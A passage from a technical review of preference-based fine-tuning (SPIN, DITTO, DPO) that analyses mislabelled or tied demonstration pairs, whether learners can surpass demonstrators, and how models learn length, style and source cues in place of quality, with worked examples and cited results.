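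Reversed pairs also occur outside summarization. In Direct Nash Optimization, the student model outperformed its teacher, and in Contrastive Preference Optimization, human translations can be worse than machine translations. If fine-tuned models can match expert authors, as *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports, even a professional's text may not always deserve the preferred label.

The summarisation studies used models that are now several generations old. Current models write better, so their outputs are probably better than the demonstrations more often today, unless the demonstrations have improved as much.

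### Equally good answers

A label can also mislead when neither response is better. Xie (2026) studied this in *Formula SPIN*, where the task is to turn a question about a table into a spreadsheet formula and a program can run both responses. If the reference is `SUM(A1:A5)` and the model writes `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5`, SPIN lowers the probability of the longer formula, although both give the same result. The longer formula may be the reference in another example, and the updates then conflict.

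Xie blames these conflicts for SPIN's instability on the task. The conflicts would average out with unlimited data, because SPIN's target includes both formulas in the same proportions as the references. With limited data, they add noise and make up a growing share of the updates as the model's real mistakes disappear.

Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, runs each sampled formula on the table and weights its pair by the outcome:

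- A formula with a different result from the reference gets a weight of 1.
- A formula with the same result but different text gets a weight between 0 and 0.25.
- A formula that fails to run, or is identical to the reference, gets a weight of 0.

The middle weight is 0.25 times the share of equivalent formulas among those in the top two groups. Xie wants this weight to start low, so that the model learns correctness before style, and to rise as wrong results become rare.

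In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through SFT and then four rounds of self-play. The benchmark, NL2Formula, has about 70,000 questions with reference formulas. The model's formula counts as an exact match if it is identical to the reference, and as a correct result if it returns the same value.

| Training | Exact match | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| Three more epochs of SFT | 68.8% | 79.2% |
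| Ordinary SPIN | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| DPO, with GPT-4.1 judging equivalent formulas | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| FormulaSPIN, equivalent formulas weighted 0 | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| FormulaSPIN, equivalent formulas weighted 0.10 | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| FormulaSPIN, adaptive weight | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Ordinary SPIN peaked at 71.9% exact match in its second round and then declined, while FormulaSPIN improved in every round. Most of the gain in correct results comes from not penalising equivalent formulas. A version that gives these formulas no weight reached 86.9%, within 0.2 points of the full method. The adaptive weight mainly raises exact match, which measures how closely the model copies the references' wording.

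The case for adapting the weight is weak. In the first round, 71.4% of the sampled formulas were identical to the reference, 83.9% (including those) gave the same result, and 4.6% had syntax errors. That leaves about 12.5% that were equivalent but written differently and 11.5% with a wrong result, so the weight would be 0.13. The same calculation for the last round gives 0.14. A weight that barely changes can't shift training much from correctness to style, and it is unclear why it should beat a fixed weight of 0.10 by 2.6 points on exact match.

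By the same counts, the problem grew. Of the formulas that differed from the reference, 44% gave the same result as the reference in the first round and 51% did in the last. Without the execution check, about half of the informative pairs would have penalised a formula that was as good as the reference, or nearly as good.

The check detects ties better than it detects reversals. It assumes the reference's result is correct, so if the reference is wrong and the model is right, the pair gets full weight and the wrong label. It can also mistake a lucky answer for an equivalent one. In a column sorted from smallest to largest, `A5` and `MAX(A1:A5)` return the same value, but only `MAX(A1:A5)` still returns the largest value if someone changes the order.

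Xie justifies the small penalty on equivalent formulas by saying that references are usually more concise and idiomatic. But when Xie inspected 500 references, about 18.3% could have been more concise or idiomatic. In building pairs for the DPO comparison, GPT-4.1 chose between formulas with equal results, and it chose the model's formula in 28.8% of all pairs. For these pairs, FormulaSPIN's penalty pushes the model towards the worse style.

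### Whether a learner can exceed its demonstrator

Shaikh and colleagues argue that DITTO can surpass the person it learns from, whereas SFT can only imitate. Their Lemma 3.1, adapted from the theory behind D-REX, gives a condition. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward minus the KL penalty,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

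where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises $J$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that DITTO produces. The lemma guarantees that $\hat\pi$ has a higher average reward than the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_E$ if

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}\left[r(x, y)\right] \;>\; \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

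The left side is the room for improvement, the best achievable value of $J$ minus the demonstrations' average quality. On the right, $\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ is the loss from imperfect training. The last term adds back the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because the lemma compares rewards without that penalty. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that DITTO should beat the demonstrator when there is room for improvement and $\hat\pi$ is closer to $\pi^*$ than to the reference model.

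The condition is less informative than it looks. Their proof relies on the identity $J(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - \alpha D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Combining this with the definition of $J$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] = J(\pi^*) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Rearranging the lemma's condition gives $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r]$, which is its conclusion that the model beats the demonstrator. The lemma is therefore a tautology, although it does separate the result into meaningful parts.

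For example, suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the reference model is right half the time. The best policy $\pi^*$ is then right 88% of the time, and $J(\pi^*)$ is 0.717. If the demonstrators are right 70% of the time, the left side is 0.017. If the trained model is right 80% of the time, the right side is −0.083, so the condition holds. The two sides differ by 0.10, which is the model's 80% minus the demonstrators' 70%.

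Nobody can check the condition without the true reward $r$. A developer can estimate how far the trained model has moved from the reference model by sampling from the trained model, but $J(\pi^*)$, $\pi^*$ and the demonstrations' average quality all depend on $r$. If DITTO's implicit reward replaces $r$, the trained model is the best policy by definition, and the condition becomes that the model's samples have a higher average implicit reward than the demonstrations. DITTO trains the model to give the demonstrations the higher implicit reward, so a successful run will tend to fail this test even if the model really is better.

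A model can outperform its demonstrators without an outside judge if their mistakes differ. Suppose 70% of demonstrators answer each question correctly and the rest make many different errors. A model that learns to imitate them perfectly, and then always gives its most probable answer, is always right. Xie uses a similar effect after training. He samples ten formulas, runs them and chooses from those with the most common result, which raised accuracy on 128 test questions from 86.7% to 93.8%. Neither approach can correct a mistake that most demonstrators share, and both help plain SFT as much as they help self-play.

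The models of Stiennon and colleagues surpassed their demonstrators because people had compared their outputs and supplied information that the demonstrations lacked.

### Filtering or relabelling pairs

A judge can score both responses in each pair, and the developer can then either reverse the labels the judge disagrees with or drop those pairs. The better choice depends on how many pairs have a model output that is better than the demonstration. The table assumes that the judge picks the better response 77% of the time, whichever source it came from, because Stiennon and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with the researchers at that rate.

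| Demonstration is worse in | Wrong labels after relabelling | Wrong labels after dropping | Pairs left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs | 23% | 2% | 74% |
| 20% of pairs | 23% | 7% | 66% |
| 50% of pairs | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| 65% of pairs | 23% | 36% | 42% |

Relabelling makes the data worse if fewer than 23% of the labels were originally wrong. Dropping pairs is better than relabelling them if demonstrations win more than half the pairs; otherwise, relabelling is better. Real judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm, so both methods work somewhat better than the table suggests.

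Dropping pairs also shifts training toward prompts where the model can still learn from the demonstrator, because the dropped prompts are mainly ones it already handles well. Relabelling keeps more prompts, but the chosen response is then often the model's own, and those pairs give it nothing new to imitate.

The judge must not score responses by their similarity to the demonstration, since that assumes the demonstration is right. Zhang and colleagues found that systems whose XSUM summaries were closer to the references, as measured by ROUGE, tended to be less faithful (rank correlation −0.27), because the references themselves were so unfaithful.

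### Checking answers and revising demonstrations

Where a program can check an answer, it replaces the judge. Running a formula takes a fraction of a second, and comparing final answers to mathematics problems is just as easy. To catch pairs in which the model's sample is better than the demonstration, as well as ties, the program needs a standard other than the demonstration, such as separately written tests, but most writing tasks have no such standard.

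Filtering the demonstrations still trains the model to imitate the demonstrator, because the demonstrator wrote all the ones that remain. To change what the model imitates, a developer can replace a demonstration with the model's response whenever a judge prefers the response, run SFT on the revised set, and repeat with the new model.

Suppose the demonstrators and the model are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. A perfect judge would raise the accuracy of the revised demonstrations to 91%. A judge who is right 77% of the time would raise it to 81%, and one who guesses would leave it at 70%. The gains shrink if the demonstrators and the model tend to fail on the same hard questions. Over several rounds, the revised set also increasingly reflects the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

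People can revise demonstrations too, as the freelance writers did. This avoids the drift but costs more per example, and it gives the model a better target only while the writers are better than the model.

### Moving to judged samples

The remaining option is to stop automatically labelling demonstrations as preferred and have a judge compare the model's own samples. The demonstrators' ability then no longer limits the model, but someone has to provide the judgments. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons and stayed in close contact with their labellers to keep the quality high. Providing enough judgments can be too much work for a single user, since training on 500 labels from one of DITTO's developers did not match training on four demonstrations.

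Judged samples contain only what the model already writes, but Stiennon and colleagues also included the human-written references among the summaries their labellers compared. The model could therefore learn something new from good references without being trained to prefer poor ones. Direct Nash Optimization likewise has its teacher's answers judged alongside the model's samples.

A developer can decide when to switch away from automatic labels by having a judge compare demonstrations with fresh samples before each round. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the win rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. The judge's errors pull the win rate towards 50%, so if demonstrations are better in 90% of pairs, a judge who is right 77% of the time would prefer them in only about 72%. If the demonstrations win about half the pairs, another round with automatic labels is likely to do more harm than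 good.

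## Style, length and source cues learned in place of quality

Even if every demonstration is better than the sample paired with it, the model may not learn what makes it better. Demonstrations and samples differ in many ways, including length, layout, phrasing and accuracy, and a label on the whole response rewards all of these differences together. The model lowers the loss fastest by learning whichever difference most reliably separates the two sources, often style.

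### A sign-off phrase against a correct answer

Suppose the phrase "I hope this helps" ends 90% of demonstrations and 10% of the model's samples. The answer is correct in 95% of demonstrations and 90% of samples, and within each source the two features are independent. The score that minimises the pairwise logistic loss is the log density ratio, so each feature's weight is the difference between its log-odds in the two sources:

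$$\text{phrase: } \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} - \log\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 4.4 \qquad\qquad \text{correctness: } \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 0.75$$

The phrase counts almost six times as much as being right.

| Response | Share of demonstrations | Share of samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the phrase | 85.5% | 9% | 2.25 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 4.5% | 1% | 1.50 |
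| Correct, without the phrase | 9.5% | 81% | −2.14 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 0.5% | 9% | −2.89 |

The phrase also slows learning about correctness. Once the phrase has its full weight, the gradient factor σ(−margin) drops from 0.5 to 0.012 in the 81% of pairs where only the demonstration contains it. Averaged over all pairs, the factor is 0.11, so the gradient towards correct answers is less than a quarter as strong as it was. If every demonstration had the phrase and no sample did, the factor would keep shrinking towards zero, and accuracy could stay close to 90%.

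Some cues are easier to learn than others that predict the label equally well. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes image networks trained on pictures in which several cues, such as an object's scale, shape and orientation, each revealed the correct label. The networks consistently relied on some cues more than others.

A model can learn a cue in place of quality even when the preference labels are accurate. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter always preferred over a wrong one. Each prompt contained an annotation that marked the correct letter. When the annotations in 300 test questions pointed to a wrong letter, the model gave that letter the highest score 81% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$ and 62% with $\beta = 0.1$.

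### When style is what the developer wants

When a model is meant to imitate one author, the sign-off phrase is part of what it should learn, so a large weight on it is correct. The same applies to writing for a particular audience. Wiliński and colleagues fitted separate discriminators for adults and children because properties such as length should count differently for each. Even a wanted style can affect tasks where it isn't wanted, as when DITTO models lost some of their ability to write code.

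The large weight on the phrase is a fault when the aim is accuracy or safe conduct. Exact imitation would still raise the example model's accuracy to 95%, and the added phrase would be harmless. The weight causes problems if training stops early, when the model has learned the phrase but its accuracy has barely changed. It also causes problems if a developer uses the score as a fixed reward, because adding the phrase then raises the reward by 4.4 points, while correcting the answer raises it by only 0.75.

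### How easily classifiers identify the source

Real sources are often easier to separate than the two in the example. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time on new responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

Controlling for length and formatting reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly. It identified which of four smaller models wrote a response with 96.3% accuracy on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph, and 91.4% when the prompt asked for plain text without formatting. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased the responses. But when one model wrote all the responses with different sampling settings, the classifier could hardly distinguish the settings.

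Human writing can be just as recognisable. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports on a classifier that used only short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. The classifier scored a random ChatGPT text as more machine-like than a random human text 99% of the time, but only 64% of the time for text from Cohere's model.

Some datasets with judged labels have nearly the same problem. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of 5,386 pairs, while the rejected responses came from models. A model could therefore match most of these labels by learning to recognise which response an expert wrote.

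*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for how much a single feature reveals when the same two sources supply every pair. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, a classifier that uses nothing else identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

In the example, this is 90% for the phrase and 52.5% for correctness. Collecting more pairs from the same sources doesn't change either figure. An average over the whole dataset can also hide a cue. If the chosen source uses bold text in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of chat answers, and the rejected source does the reverse, bold text predicts nothing overall, but within each topic its presence or absence identifies the chosen response 80% of the time.

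The paper's data contain both length and formatting cues. When Qwen3-4B's responses were preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a judged mixture of responses from many models. Pairs from OLMo 2 models did not have this length gap. But on mathematics problems, a classifier given 11 formatting features separated chosen from rejected responses fairly well for one OLMo 2 pair, and perfectly for another pair of models. Models trained on a single pair of sources also became much better at ranking their training pairs without a matching gain on benchmarks.

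### Length and formatting in reward models and DPO

These cues also affect training on ordinary comparisons. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found that a reward model's scores for 4,000 responses from an SFT model correlated strongly with length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), DPO lengthened responses by 15%, 22% and 64% on three datasets.

According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), human judges, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour certain formats, including lists, links, bold text and emojis. A reward model developed a significant format bias when biased data made up less than 1% of its training data. Automatically labelling demonstrations as preferred can introduce far more biased data, since a demonstrator's habit may distinguish the chosen response in most pairs.

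DPO may not learn about correctness even when both responses come from the same source. In *Decomposing the Delta*, one 4-billion-parameter model wrote both responses to each mathematics problem. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% after training to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, and 56.6% after training to prefer the incorrect ones. Correctness made some difference, but other properties of the pairs evidently mattered more.

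### Safety training with another model's responses

The most direct evidence that source cues can cause harm comes from safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran SFT on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained them with DPO on preference pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the worst harmfulness score. The table shows averages across the six models.

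| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Response people preferred in the original dataset | Own sample | 57% |
| Larger model's response | Own sample | 55% |
| GPT-4o's response | Own sample | 54% |
| Best of six similar-sized models, according to a reward model | Worst of the same six | 28% |
| Original dataset's human-labelled pairs | | 26% |
| Best of 11 models, according to a reward model | Worst of the same 11 | 22% |
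| Best own sample, according to a reward model | Worst own sample | 14% |

When a general dataset replaced the safety prompts, all the methods scored similarly on five standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily the two sources can be separated. A linear classifier distinguished GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. When both responses were the model's own, the classifier's scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. When chosen and rejected responses were too alike, they probably differed too little in safety for the model to learn much. This fits the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in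 which DPO on pairs of very similar refusals made models refuse less often.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. The three worst methods labelled pairs without judging the responses, while the best used a reward model to select them. Most of the improvement, from over 50% to 22%, already appeared when a reward model chose among responses from 11 sources. Whether a model's own samples beat that mixed pool also depends on the measure. On a cruder keyword test, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against models trained on their own samples and 36% against those trained on the pool, although the three unjudged methods were still the worst.

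An earlier result also suggests that a source cue doesn't always ruin training. Sun and van der Schaar ran DPO with GPT-4's answers preferred to the initial model's samples, and public reward models scored the resulting model higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than one trained with DPO on human comparisons. But the reward models may be biased towards GPT-4's style, and the experiment didn't test resistance to attacks.

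### Loss of diversity

Learning a source's habits too strongly also makes responses more alike. In the sign-off example, 10% of demonstrations lack the phrase. An exact round of SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ reproduces that share in the model's responses, but a round with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the phrase's frequency in them from 10% to 99.9%.

SFT already reduces diversity, so comparisons aren't the only cause. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's output was less varied after SFT than when the pretrained model was prompted with examples. An alternative loss called GEM kept diversity at about the pretrained level. Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model becomes more accurate, so *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) measured the diversity of models fine-tuned on games against the maximum possible at the same accuracy. Most fell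 below that maximum, and much of the loss came in the first few epochs.

Direct measurements for SPIN are lacking, and the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of self-play. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), models trained by negotiating with copies of themselves used a shrinking vocabulary in a partly competitive game, though they still played well with people. *R-Diverse* (2026), which studies training where one model writes problems for another to solve, warns that problems can look varied but require the same reasoning skills, so counting distinct words can overstate diversity. A developer using SPIN could sample several responses per prompt after each round and compare their approaches as well as their wording.

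### Testing for a source cue

Before training, a developer can fit a simple classifier to surface features such as length, headings, lists and stock phrases, then see how often it identifies the chosen response on new prompts. The developer should run it separately on each type of prompt, since a feature that is more common in chosen responses on one topic may be more common in rejected responses on another, and the two effects can cancel out. High accuracy shows that the model could learn to rely on these features, but not that it will. A classifier that reads the full text, like the one in *More is Less*, is harder to interpret because it may also detect real differences in quality.

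After training, the most revealing test uses pairs from a single source. In the sign-off example, compare the ideal score with one that has learned only the phrase, splitting ties evenly:

| Test pairs | Ideal score | Phrase only |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration against own sample | 90.5% | 90% |
| Correct own sample against wrong own sample | 91% | 50% |

The two scores perform almost the same on the usual validation set, but pairs from a single source show which one ignores correctness. Wiliński and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, where a discriminator that separated demonstrations from samples well helped only modestly in choosing among one model's samples.

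*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses a harder test, giving the worse answer an advantage in style by making it longer or adding formatting while keeping the better answer concise. Judgments based on written criteria generally became less accurate, most sharply for chat and safety. Comparing each answer with alternative responses when writing the criteria reduced the drop.

### Removing the cues

The obvious remedy, matching length and format, failed in the one direct test. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 51% of attacks on the baseline model succeeded. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test requests, the changes to 49% and 53% could easily be due to chance. The controls may not have helped because other cues still reveal a response's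 source, which Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify over 90% of the time even when length or format was restricted.

Researchers have also tried to correct the reward itself:

- *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to learn how the reward changes with length, including nonlinear effects. It reports improvements with both DPO and best-of-N selection.
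- *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalises reward models for relying on length. Stronger penalties led them to rank shorter responses higher.
- Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, constrained a discriminator that had been using irrelevant details in camera images, and trained better robot controllers than standard GAIL did.

The first two address only length, and someone has to identify any other cue before correcting it.

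Rewriting both responses in one style can remove several cues at once. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about medical images. Pairs without style control gave the worst results on both benchmarks. For longer answers on one benchmark, accuracy was 55.4% when both responses were written in the model's own style and 52.4% when both were written in the style of the reference answers. The surface-feature test is worth repeating on the rewritten pairs, since a classifier can often identify the source even after rephrasing.

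These cues can be reduced further by using pairs of responses that differ only in what matters. Contrastive revisions improve the model's own response, whereas *VaPR* (2025) describes targeted edits that turn a good response into a rejected one of similar length and style. Applying such edits to demonstrations would put the demonstrator's phrasing in both responses, but the rejected response would no longer show the model's own mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts for changing one property at a time, such as jargon or vagueness. These prompts are also useful for checking whether a reward model responds to that property.

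Drawing responses from more sources weakens the influence of any one writer's habits. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using responses from nine models without a judge improved the average result for three of four trained models compared with using single pairs, but results were still much worse than with judged data.

Running SFT on the demonstrations first may also help. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO to prefer demonstrations to saved samples. When they applied DPO directly to the original model, the trained model won only 47% of untied comparisons with the original. When they applied it after SFT, the trained model won 82% of untied comparisons with the original, compared with 79% for SFT alone.

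Sun and van der Schaar expect the opposite for reward models, arguing that SFT narrows the gap in quality and leaves mainly differences in style. Either outcome is possible. If SFT raised the phrase's frequency to 85% and accuracy to 91%, the phrase's weight would fall to 0.46, below correctness at 0.63. If SFT instead raised them to 70% and 94%, the phrase's weight would be 1.35 and correctness's 0.19, so style would dominate even more than before. Measuring both features in fresh samples after SFT would show which case applies.
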